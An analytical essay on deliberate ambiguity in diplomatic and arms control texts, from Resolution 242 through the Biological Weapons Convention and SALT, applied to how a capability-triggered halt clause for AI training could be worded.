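# Constructive ambiguity in arms control texts and its cost for AI halt commitments

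## What does it mean to leave a treaty term vague on purpose?

Constructive ambiguity is the "deliberate use of ambiguous language on a sensitive issue" for a political purpose, according to a dictionary of diplomacy by G. R. Berridge and Lorna Lloyd, quoted in *Norm-instability as a Strategy in International Lawmaking* (Martínez Esponda, 2023). It lets parties who disagree on a point accept the same text, because each can read the words its own way and put off the argument. Treaties also contain plenty of unplanned ambiguity because, as Byers (2004) points out in *Agreeing to Disagree*, delegates have to settle complicated questions in very little time. The term covers only the cases in which negotiators saw that the words were unclear and kept them anyway.

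Writers generally credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, as Byers does in a later article, *Still agreeing to disagree*. Kissinger often used it to explain how he worked in late 1973, when he was US secretary of state and was mediating between Egypt and Israel after the October war. The agreement he helped to broker that November provided for talks "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions". Egypt took this as a promise that Israeli troops would go back to those lines, while Israel took it as a promise to talk.

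His best-known example is a year older. In a 2018 Nixon Foundation interview, James Sebenius, co-author of *Kissinger the Negotiator*, explained that American and Chinese officials had met more than 160 times without progress on Taiwan, because the governments in Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the rightful government of all China. Kissinger reworked a half-forgotten formula from the 1950s. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China, and added that it did not challenge that position. The drafters did not specify which government was the rightful one. Sebenius admires the device but warns that if the wording only hides a basic disagreement that is unlikely to narrow, the parties have delayed their trouble and may have made it worse.

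The practice is much older than the phrase, and it had a bad reputation for most of its history. *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (Pehar, 2005) quotes François de Callières, who warned in an eighteenth-century manual for negotiators that an obscure article gives a pretext to any ruler who wants to restart the war. It also quotes Kissinger himself, who complained in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* that the Soviet Union used ambiguity to keep the West hesitating.

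### Resolution 242

The standard example predates Kissinger's time in office. In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War. That November the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) set out principles for a peace. One of them, in the English text, is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The French text, which has equal authority, has "des territoires occupés". *Des* is a contraction of *de les*, so a French reader naturally takes the phrase to mean "from the occupied territories", meaning all of them.

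The verbatim record of the session, the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), contains both readings. Before the vote, India's representative said that India understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories", listed them, and made India's vote conditional on that understanding. Lord Caradon, the British representative who had sponsored the draft, neither confirmed nor denied this. He replied that every delegation had its own interpretation, but "it is only the resolution that will bind us". All fifteen members then voted in favour. Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, who attended without a vote, told the Council that India was reading in words which the drafters had "deliberately and not accidentally excluded". The French representative said that the French text was unambiguous on withdrawal.

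India, Mali and Nigeria had written a clearer draft that called for withdrawal from all the occupied territories. They set it aside because, according to Nigeria's representative, the parties to the conflict had not agreed to co-operate with a UN envoy on those terms. Guy de Lacharrière, a French jurist whom Byers quotes, recalled that some delegates would accept only the French version and others only the English, so no resolution could have passed without the mismatch. His account and Eban's remark are good evidence that the ambiguity was intended, though Caradon insisted in public that the wording was clear.

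The dispute continued after the vote. An analysis from the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli research institute, argues that the resolution does not ask Israel to leave all the territories, and that it recommends negotiating a withdrawal to agreed borders. The Indian and French statements of 1967 support the opposite view. Syria's representative had correctly complained before the vote that the draft had no timetable or method for the withdrawal, but the Council did provide an envoy to promote a settlement. The unclear words were therefore a starting point for talks, and no government had to act on them immediately.

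Resolution 242 is a Security Council decision, not a treaty, but treaty drafters use the same technique. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, for instance, finds several types of deliberate ambiguity in the water annex of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, generality and silence

People apply the term "constructive ambiguity" to at least four kinds of unclear text. Political scientists tend to use words like "ambiguity" and "vagueness" interchangeably, as Canfil (2026) notes in *Convergent Flexibility*. Philosophers of language distinguish them more strictly, which is useful here because the four kinds fail in different ways.

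Ambiguity in the narrow sense means that an expression has two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean the animal or the club. A treaty example is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). One sentence lets states refuse patents on plants, and the next requires them to protect plant varieties, by patents or some other effective system. Byers thinks the contradiction was intentional. A lawyer can use it to argue either that states may keep plants out of patent-style protection or that they may not.

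A term is vague when the limits of its application are unclear. "Bald" has one meaning, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Effective", in the same TRIPS clause, is also vague. A state with no protection for plant varieties plainly fails the test, and a state with strict, well-enforced rules plainly passes. The treaty doesn't specify where the line between them falls, so a state with weak rules can say that it complies while its critics say that it doesn't.

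A general term covers a broad class but can still have sharp boundaries. "One of my sisters" does not specify which sister, but it is clear who counts as one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which includes gases invented later. Canfil treats breadth and sharpness as independent properties, and tested their effects in an experiment with 450 legal professionals.

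A treaty is silent on a point when its text doesn't address it, even though somebody will have to decide it later. The Hostages Convention of 1979 is a clear example. Three years earlier, Israeli commandos had freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda without Uganda's consent, and governments disagreed bitterly about whether that was lawful. The drafters neither granted nor denied a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory, because reopening the question would have broken up the negotiations.

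A single phrase can be unclear in more than one way. Resolution 242 omits "the" before "territories", so the phrase could mean all the territories or only some of them. If it means some, the text doesn't specify which.

### The parts of a trigger clause

Unclear wording matters most in a trigger clause, the provision that fixes when an obligation or a right begins to apply. A famous example is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", with no mention of who must carry out the attack. Martínez Esponda reports that the negotiators of 1945 never discussed the point, so the omission was probably an oversight. Governments have still left the question unsettled for more than 75 years, and since the attacks of September 2001 they have argued openly over whether a state may invoke self-defence against a terrorist group. He argues that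 an unsettled rule suits many of them because they can act, or object, without having to change the law. An accidental gap can become deliberate in this way, when nobody with the power to close it wants to.

A complete trigger clause has five elements:

1. The condition: the fact that sets off the obligation.
2. The standard of proof: how strong the evidence must be before the parties treat that fact as established.
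3. The burden of proof: which side loses if the evidence falls short.
4. The decision rule: who makes the finding, and by what vote or procedure.
5. The consequence: what the parties must then do.

In a criminal trial, the condition is that the accused committed the crime, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, a jury decides, and the consequence is a sentence. Changing any one of these elements changes how often people go to prison, even if the definition of the crime stays the same.

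The standard of proof needs more explanation. Lawyers have several in common use, and roughly in order of strictness they are:

| Standard | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Specific evidence that would lead a sensible person to believe the fact, with other explanations still open |
| Balance of probabilities | The fact is more likely true than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable, and the remaining doubts are weak |
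| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible alternative explanation is left |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The evidence settles the matter |

The last two standards are similar. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave, and lawyers often compare this to the criminal standard. Only the balance of probabilities has an obvious numerical meaning, which is a probability above 50 per cent. Judges mostly decline to put figures on the other standards.

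Treaty drafters can specify a standard when they want to. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires more proof as the consequences become more severe. Judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

### A sample halt clause

A halt commitment is a promise by states to stop specified AI training once a stated condition holds. The condition could be a date or the size of a training run. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment makes the case for using a capability instead, meaning something dangerous that a model can do. Under what he calls an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and development pauses until they are. His main example of such a "tripwire" capability is being able to talk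 an untrained person through making a chemical or biological weapon.

Karnofsky gives two reasons that carry over to a treaty. The first is that the rule places no burden on models without the capability. The second is that people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same rule. Those who expect it soon get protection, and those who expect it late or never think they are agreeing to little more than some testing. This resembles constructive ambiguity, except that the parties disagree about the future and the wording can be entirely clear.

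In its shortest form, such a clause might read:

> If a model is found to have a capability named in Annex A, each Party shall halt all training runs that use more computing power than the amount stated in Annex B.

The text contains the condition and the consequence, and careful annexes could make both precise. (A real treaty would also need a rule for ending the halt.) The other three elements depend on the words "is found", which don't identify who makes the finding. It could be the company that built the model, that company's government, a rival government with its own intelligence, or a joint body that votes. The words also don't specify how much evidence a finding requires, or who loses when the evidence is mixed. In the terms above, these omissions are silence. Adding "on credible evidence" would replace part of that silence with vagueness.

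The gap is large because of the kind of evidence testers can get. Nobody can run the experiment Karnofsky describes as decisive, which would give untrained people a model and some basic equipment and see whether they managed to produce and release a weapon. Testers can instead have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may or may not have it.

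Suppose one government's testing institute reports that a foreign model answers such questions better than human experts. A government that reads "found" as "found on reasonable grounds" could say that the halt has begun. If it reads the word as requiring conclusive evidence, it could say so only after an experiment that nobody will perform. The burden of proof matters just as much. If developers must show that a model lacks the capability, a high score on an easy test is enough to stop them, because they can no longer point to a low one. If the accusing state must show that the model has the capability, the same score proves very little, and training continues.

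## Why do states choose vague wording, and does it win signatures?

Negotiators could complete a trigger clause with a few more sentences, so when experienced diplomats leave part of it open they usually have a reason. Political scientists tend to discuss those reasons in a vocabulary that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) set out in *The Concept of Legalization*. They describe how law-like an agreement is along three dimensions:

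- Obligation is how strongly the agreement binds its parties in law.
- Precision is how clearly its rules define the conduct they require, permit or forbid.
- Delegation is how far the parties have given a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply the rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be strong on one and weak on another. Obligation, for example, ranges from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses, to texts in which the parties expressly deny any intention to be bound. Most arms control agreements contain an escape clause copied from the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It lets a party withdraw if that party "decides that extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. This trigger clause has a vague condition but a clear decision rule, because the state that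 wants to leave decides whether the condition has been met.

In a companion article, two of the five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, abbreviate the scores as letters in braces. {O,P,D} stands for high obligation, high precision and high delegation. A small letter means a moderate level and a dash means a low one. In this notation, some of the agreements that Abbott and colleagues discuss look like this:

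| Agreement | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property | {O,P,D} | Binding and detailed, with WTO tribunals to settle disputes |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | {O,P,-} | Binding and exact, but no outside body interprets them |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | {O,-,-} | Binding, but most of its commitments are general or merely encourage action |
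| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | {-,p,-} | Expressly non-binding, moderately precise |

These codes rate whole agreements, so they don't show when a treaty is exact on nearly every page but unclear in the one clause under dispute. TRIPS rates high on precision, yet it contains the sentences on plant varieties that Byers used as an example of deliberate contradiction. A halt agreement with careful annexes and the unclear phrase "is found" would have the same problem.

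### Reasons to choose softer law

Abbott and Snidal call an agreement "soft" if it is weak on any of the three dimensions, so vague wording is only one way to soften a text. They argue that soft agreements are easier to reach, because negotiating exact, binding terms is slow and each side checks every line for what it might lose. Governments that don't know how a problem will develop can also avoid promises they may regret, and tighten the text once they know more. States give up less control over their own decisions under a soft agreement, and those with different interests or unequal power can compromise more easily.

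This approach worked for the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention committed its parties to little, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules on the chemicals that destroy ozone.

Not all of these reasons specifically favour vague wording, and concern for sovereignty can lead a state to prefer exact terms. Vague terms give discretion to whoever interprets them, so a state keeps more control by insisting on exact terms when the interpreter is an international court. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense", which Abbott and colleagues explain as an attempt to limit the court's authority. Vague terms should appeal most to a state worried about sovereignty when no outsider has the power to apply them.

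*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) begins with the puzzle of why states often forgo tools that would make their promises more credible, even though everyone agrees that international law is weakly enforced. Guzman (2003) had listed the available tools: formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring. Each gives a state more to lose by breaking its promise. Large companies, by contrast, rarely sign an important final agreement that no court can enforce.

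Guzman and Meyer define soft law as non-binding law, however exact its wording, so their explanations are about obligation and apply to precision only by analogy. The distinction matters in practice because the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an export duty that is binding but vague, and its detail comes from the non-binding guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that export nuclear materials.

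Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations. The simplest is coordination. When states only need a common practice and nobody gains by departing from it, as with shared procedures for inspecting ships, a non-binding memorandum is enough and takes less paperwork. The second is that states expect some rules to go out of date. If breaking a rule carries little penalty, a leading state can break an obsolete one to push the others towards something better, though ordinary cheating then carries less penalty too. Guzman and Meyer call this the "delegation theory" because it leaves the updating to particular states. It has little to do with delegation to courts. The third concerns tribunals. A ruling binds at most the parties to the case, but it shapes what every other state takes the rule to mean, so states that want closer cooperation can use a tribunal to develop the law without getting every state's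 consent.

The remaining explanation is loss avoidance. A company that breaks a contract pays damages, and the other side receives the money. A state that breaks a treaty suffers retaliation or a loss of reputation, and nobody gains what it loses. Harder law therefore deters more violations but increases the parties' joint loss from each one that still occurs. Suppose a hard treaty lowers the chance of a violation from 30 to 20 per cent but raises the joint loss from sanctions after a violation from 10 units to 25. The expected loss from sanctions rises from 3 units (0.3 × 10) to 5 (0.2 × 25). The hard treaty is worth having only if the 10-point drop in the chance of a violation prevents more than 2 units of expected harm, so the violation itself must do more than 20 units of harm.

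The same reasoning applies fairly well to vague wording, which makes violations harder to prove and so harder to punish. It suggests that vague wording suits agreements whose violation would do modest damage, but is a much worse choice for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Guzman and Meyer also reject, or at least qualify, two popular explanations. The first is that cautious governments like soft law because it leaves them room for manoeuvre. It leaves their partners the same room, which raises the risk that those partners will back out, so the net effect depends on the case. This objection applies directly to vague terms and is probably the most important one for rivals who don't trust each other. The second is that governments use soft law to avoid their own legislatures. Treaties have sat in the US Senate for decades, but most governments face no comparable check, and an American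 president can often use an executive agreement instead.

Critics also question the hope that soft texts will mature into hard ones, as the ozone treaties did. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, accept that this tends to happen when powerful states agree on what they want. But they argue that when powerful states disagree about who should gain and lose, each promotes its own rules in whichever international body favours it most. States then use new soft law to undermine existing hard law, which becomes less certain. Their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

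### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe a similar choice as one between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard, meaning a loosely worded norm. A legislature that writes a rule decides in advance which conduct is unacceptable, while a standard leaves that decision to a court, which makes it afterwards, when it knows the facts.

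Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar, argued that rules take more work to write, because the drafters have to decide their content beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, because somebody has to decide their content in each case. A rule therefore makes sense for a situation that comes up constantly, like speeding, and a standard for one that is rare or hard to foresee. By that argument, a standard seems to suit a clause for halting AI training, since governments might use the clause once or never.

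But the argument holds only if somebody has the authority to make the wording precise later. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase, and US courts and agencies have built up increasingly precise precedent around it. The founders of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing agreements outright, but they also wrote a general ban on agreements that distort competition, which the European Court could apply to schemes nobody had thought of yet.

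Most areas of international relations have few institutions like these. Abbott and colleagues observe that in these areas the states that a vague norm is supposed to govern mostly interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. States applying the norm then also have to argue about what it means. If the clause is used only once, they will have no earlier decisions to settle the argument.

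### What studies of participation found

If vague wording wins signatures, vaguer treaties should have more members, other things being equal. Researchers usually count ratifications instead of signatures. A signature ends the negotiation and records a government's consent to the text, but ratification binds the country to the treaty and often requires a vote in the legislature.

Most of this research is about a broader claim, known as the "depth versus participation" dilemma, that the more an agreement demands of its members, the fewer members it will have. In a well-known example, negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased.

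A treaty's depth, meaning how much it demands, is separate from its precision, so a vague treaty can demand more than an exact one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour. A sign that tells them to "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

Three studies bear on the question. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested how the design of environmental treaties affects their membership. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, looked specifically at vagueness in a few climate and ozone agreements. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, drew a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations.

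| Study | Sample | Measure of precision | Outcome studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernauer and colleagues | 211 global environmental treaties and protocols | Whether the text sets a numerical target | Number of ratifications by 2006 |
| Kassab and Zaki | 5 agreements, 1980–2018 | A 12-point index, with half the points for monitoring, sanctions and aid | Whether a country ratifies, and its carbon emissions |
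| Koremenos | 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security | One of hundreds of recorded details, but not the subject of this paper | Whether the text provides for punishment |

Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with numerical targets attracted about 30 per cent fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them, after controlling for the treaty's subject, how long it had been open and its other design features. Their model's coefficient for a target is −0.356, which multiplies the expected number of ratifications by e^−0.356, or 0.70. The uncertainty is large, as the reported standard error gives a 95 per cent range from roughly 4 to 49 per cent fewer.

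Other features mattered as much or more. Treaties with aid for developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as those without, and treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29 per cent more. The increase was clearest where the treaty sent disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice, which counts against the view that states avoid delegation to protect their sovereignty. Bernauer and colleagues suggest that states value having someone to clarify ambiguous terms. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no detectable difference, though this may only mean that such clauses in environmental treaties are too weak to deter states from ratifying.

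The 30 per cent figure is the best statistical evidence here that looser wording helps, but it only partly reflects wording. Numerical targets are usually demanding as well as precise, so a government that stays out may object to the precision, or it may simply not want to cut its emissions by that much. The coding also counts a treaty with exact duties but no numbers as imprecise. Bernauer and colleagues tried a finer scale, but most of the treaties didn't fit its categories and the coding became unreliable. A study of targets also provides little evidence about trigger clauses, where the missing element might be the standard of proof or the decision rule.

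Kassab and Zaki found the opposite, that countries were less likely to ratify vaguer agreements, but their statistics deserve little weight. They gave each country a vagueness score by multiplying an agreement's score by one if the country had ratified it and by zero if it hadn't. They then used this score to predict ratification, so the predictor already contained the outcome. One version of the model accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation, which is more a sign of this flaw than of a good model. They also found that vagueness went with higher carbon emissions, but that result relies on the same score, and the study covered only five agreements, which is very few to generalise from.

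Their theory is more useful. In their model, a country joins an agreement partly to raise the bar for everybody else, and accepts the burden of complying in return. Vague wording reduces that burden, because the country can stay closer to what it would have done anyway, but it also reduces what the country can expect from the others. In the published version of *Agree to disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2025) conclude that precision drives countries away only when their administrative capacities are very uneven, or when many of them have little capacity. When most parties can carry out what they promise, a more precise text attracts more of them. If a model of pollution treaties applies to AI at all, an agreement between two capable states falls under this last case.

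Koremenos's sample shows where vague terms occur, though it can't show whether they attract members. About 2 per cent of its economic agreements use very or somewhat vague language, compared with almost 40 per cent of its human rights agreements. Human rights agreements also attract more reservations, statements by which a state opts out of particular provisions. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos, 2012), 32 per cent of human rights agreements have at least one reservation, compared with 13 per cent of security agreements and 1 per cent of economic ones. Koremenos sets out to explain such differences by the problems that states are trying to solve, instead of treating human rights as a special case.

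*What's Left Out and Why?* applies the same approach to silence. Formal punishment clauses appear in 46 per cent of the economic agreements but only 17 per cent of the security agreements. The paper predicts from the parties' incentives which agreements ought to have such a clause, then looks closely at those that don't. Its leading example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the temptation to cheat is strong and the text provides no punishment. The paper argues that states left the clause out on purpose and understood that punishment could follow anyway. If that is right, members of a treaty that doesn't mention punishment may still expect it, but leaving the clause out works only as long as they share that understanding.

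### The selection problem

States don't distribute vague wording at random. They tend to choose it where they disagree most, and treaties on those subjects would have trouble attracting members however the drafters wrote them. This means that a simple count of members can get the effect of vagueness backwards. Here is an invented example with two problems, one easy and one hard:

| Problem | Members if the text is precise | Members if the text is vague |
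|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 160 |
| Hard | 60 | 100 |

Vague wording adds members in both rows, 10 in one and 40 in the other. Suppose negotiators write precisely when they can, so the easy problem gets a precise treaty and the hard problem gets a vague one. An observer who compares the precise treaty's 150 members with the vague treaty's 100 would wrongly conclude that vagueness reduces membership by 50.

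Bernauer and colleagues recognise the difficulty and think it probably makes their estimate too small. Negotiators who want a large membership drop the targets they expect to deter states, so the targets left in the data are the ones states could accept. The bias could also run in the other direction, because governments write numerical targets when they want costly changes, as in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and the cost would deter some countries whatever the wording.

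To separate these effects, a researcher would need something that influenced treaty wording but did not affect membership in any other way. Bernauer and colleagues write that finding one for each of their eight design features "seems impossible". They repeated the analysis separately for rich, poor, large, small, democratic and autocratic countries, and the main results held. That makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from a few powerful states that got the texts they wanted, but it doesn't remove the selection problem.

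Datasets also omit failed negotiations, since a treaty that collapsed because its draft was too clear has no ratifications to count. The Security Council record has a similar gap. India, Mali and Nigeria set aside their draft before the Council adopted Resolution 242, so there is no vote on it to compare with the unanimous vote for the vaguer text. In a case like that, there may have been no agreement without vague wording, and only the records and memories of the people involved can show this. Those accounts are decent evidence that vague wording sometimes rescues a deal, but they don't show how often it does, or whether a patient negotiator could have found a clearer text that everyone would accept.

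### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The statistics can't show how much vague wording helps on average, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states will join a precise treaty. It opened for signature in 1993 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Guzman and Meyer cite it as an extremely detailed agreement and contrast it with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they call quite vague. Nearly every state belongs to both. The Biological Weapons Convention is much shorter and leaves important terms undefined, but it has no more members than the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it opened two decades earlier.

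The environmental treaties in Bernauer and colleagues show the same lack of a simple pattern:

| Treaty | Numerical targets | Enforcement provisions | Ratifications by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on Climate Change | No | No | 170 |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | 164 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | Yes | 109 |
| Convention on the High Seas | No | No | 59 |
| Convention on Migratory Species | No | No | 59 |

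Precision may not be what made the Chemical Weapons Convention popular. The convention is one of only six agreements in Koremenos's sample of 234 that offer help to members that have trouble complying, and one of three that combine such help with provisions for punishment. Judging by the environmental treaties, the offer of help may have attracted members regardless of the rest of the text. Most of the countries that joined had no chemical weapons to give up, so they lost little by accepting exact rules. The text is also imprecise in places, as the later dispute over the novichok nerve agents showed.

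The number of members is also a poor measure of success for this kind of treaty. A ban on chemical weapons could have had 150 members and still failed if the countries with the largest stockpiles had stayed out. The United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks, both ratified the detailed text in 1997.

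## What became of arms control treaties with undefined terms?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The text does not list forbidden organisms or set a numerical limit on how much of any organism a laboratory may keep. The legality of a flask of anthrax bacteria therefore depends on whether its owner is testing a vaccine or planning an attack.

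Some of that openness was hard to avoid, because vaccine makers and weapons makers grow the same organisms in the same equipment, but leaving out an inspection system was a choice. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (Beard, 2007) describes the convention as crippled by compromises that the great powers made for their own security. Western governments didn't want foreign inspectors near their military and commercial secrets, and American planners wanted to keep up enough research to avoid a technological surprise. President Richard Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when American officers saw little military use for them. He reportedly told his staff that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em", so a weak treaty would have seemed a small risk to his government.

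The convention leaves each member to police its own territory. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, but by 2007 no state had made such a complaint.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it on a huge scale, running a secret weapons programme for about twenty years. Without inspections, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could check what the other was doing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the military's role only in 1992. A senior defector from the programme, whom Beard quotes, recalled that many generals doubted the weapons were useful but thought it "dangerous, if not outrageous, to be behind the West in anything". There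 is some evidence that the United States deliberately led Moscow to believe that American work was continuing, so that the Soviets would waste money on their own programme.

Vague wording did little to cause this violation. No reading of "peaceful purposes" covers a plant that makes anthrax for weapons, and the Soviet government hid the programme because it had no legal defence for it. A more exact text would not have made the violation easier to detect.

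The vagueness mattered more once inspections began. From 1992, American, British and Russian officials visited one another's laboratories without agreed criteria for identifying a forbidden programme. The Americans believed they had found clear evidence of continuing weapons work at several Russian sites. After Russian officials toured plants owned by the drug company Pfizer in Indiana and Connecticut, Russian state media accused the company of making biological weapons. The visits stopped after 1994, when the governments couldn't agree on access to military sites.

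The United States later tested the limits of the treaty's wording. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ plant from commercially available parts, to learn how hard this was and whether such a plant gave off detectable signs. They also planned to obtain or reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax to test their vaccine against it. The government considered this work defensive and therefore legal, but a former American arms control official said that other countries would call it a dangerous violation. Both readings were plausible because the treaty doesn't specify how far a country may go in building a threat in order to study it.

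By then the members had spent years trying to repair the treaty. They began with voluntary exchanges of information, but only 70 of 139 members sent in any data between 1987 and 1995, and only 11 took part every year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*. In 1994 they set up a negotiating group to write a binding protocol. Its chairman produced a compromise draft in April 2001, with four main parts:

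- Members would have to declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites that a government could most easily turn to weapons work.
- Other members could ask questions about a declaration and, in some cases, visit.
- Inspectors would visit randomly chosen sites to check that declarations were accurate.
- Inspectors could investigate a suspected violation at short notice, at any site.

The draft also replaced some vague terms with numbers. For instance, a site that produced listed germs would have to be declared if its fermenters held 50 litres or more in total.

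The new administration of George W. Bush reviewed the draft, found 37 serious problems and walked out of the talks that July. In a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), it predicted that the protocol "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" and would put military and business secrets at risk. Other delegations accepted that the draft was flawed but thought it struck a fair balance. Ward (2004) defends the American decision and traces the failure to the mandate that governments had given the group in 1994. Ward argues that the United States and its allies would eventually have had to abandon the talks or accept a text that harmed the convention. In December 2001 the United States insisted on ending the group's mandate, and the convention still has no inspection system.

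The American objection has some force. If the legality of a fermenter depends on its owner's intentions, an inspector who finds one has proved very little. A vague condition can become an argument against the verification that might have compensated for its vagueness. Governments have partly compensated with shared lists of germs and equipment whose export they control, but the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* points out that those lists are voluntary and only some countries take part.

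### Was the wording to blame?

Beard argues that undefined terms, along with the lack of inspections, weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. States cooperate more readily when they can recognise cheating, and a clear rule makes cheating harder to excuse. States also rarely let an outside tribunal clarify vague terms in a treaty on which their security depends. As a result, the Soviet biological weapons programme went unpunished for two decades, and in 2003 American officials cited a biological threat that turned out not to exist to help justify invading Iraq.

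By contrast, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that the convention's broad definition, based on intent, is resilient and "future-proof". They have a point, since the drafters in 1972 couldn't have listed organisms that genetic engineers would create decades later, and members have repeatedly agreed at review conferences that the ban covers such organisms.

These positions are closer than they look, because Beard also warns against a list of permitted types or quantities, which a state could use to weaken the general ban. He wants special scrutiny for activities that an attacker needs and a doctor mostly doesn't. The convention's general coverage of germs has held up well, but members have argued ever since about its vague test of purpose.

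Clearer rules don't seem to have deterred poor countries from joining treaties. When Beard wrote, 24 of the 31 poorer UN members outside the Biological Weapons Convention had joined the far more detailed Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Missiles: "heavy" and "impedes verification"

The United States and the Soviet Union could spend years negotiating exact numbers of missiles and still leave important terms open. One cause was that they disagreed about what to settle first. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Soviet negotiators wanted agreement in principle before the details of monitoring, while the Americans wanted the reverse. During test ban talks in the 1950s, the Soviet ambassador complained that the two sides were arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The Americans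 worried that they might shoot the bear and then find that nothing would preserve the skin. Unclear wording let both sides sign before they had settled that disagreement.

The first strategic arms talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building new launchers for "heavy" missiles. The United States proposed a dividing line of 70 cubic metres, but the Soviet delegation refused, to protect new missiles its country was developing. The United States then issued a unilateral statement that it would treat as heavy any missile "significantly" bigger than the largest existing light one. The Soviet side replied that it did not agree.

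Soon afterwards the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, whose weight fell between those of its existing light and heavy missiles. Koplow (1989) recounts in *Constitutional Bait and Switch* that some members of Congress were furious. Henry Kissinger had described the American statement to them as a safeguard. He later conceded that it was "open to question" whether the United States could hold the Soviet Union to a statement it had rejected. The American government accepted that the SS-19 broke no rule. The next treaty, SALT II, defined a heavy missile and classed the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light ones. The undefined term had favored the country that wanted to build, and the later definition accommodated the missile it had already built.

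SALT II, signed in 1979, also left a term undefined. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Each country listened to the other's signals to check that new missiles stayed within the limits. The United States wanted to ban the encryption of this data, and the Soviet Union refused. They settled on a text that allowed encryption except where it "impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty.

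Graham and Ifft (1991), who were both American arms control officials, call this ambiguity intentional and "a calculated risk" in *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties*. They report that the worst then happened. The Soviet Union encrypted more of the data from its newest missiles, the United States accused it of a violation, and Moscow answered that the practice did not impede verification. The treaty set no test for deciding who was right. To prove its case, the United States would have had to show which measurements it needed and couldn't get any other way, and this would have revealed much about its spying.

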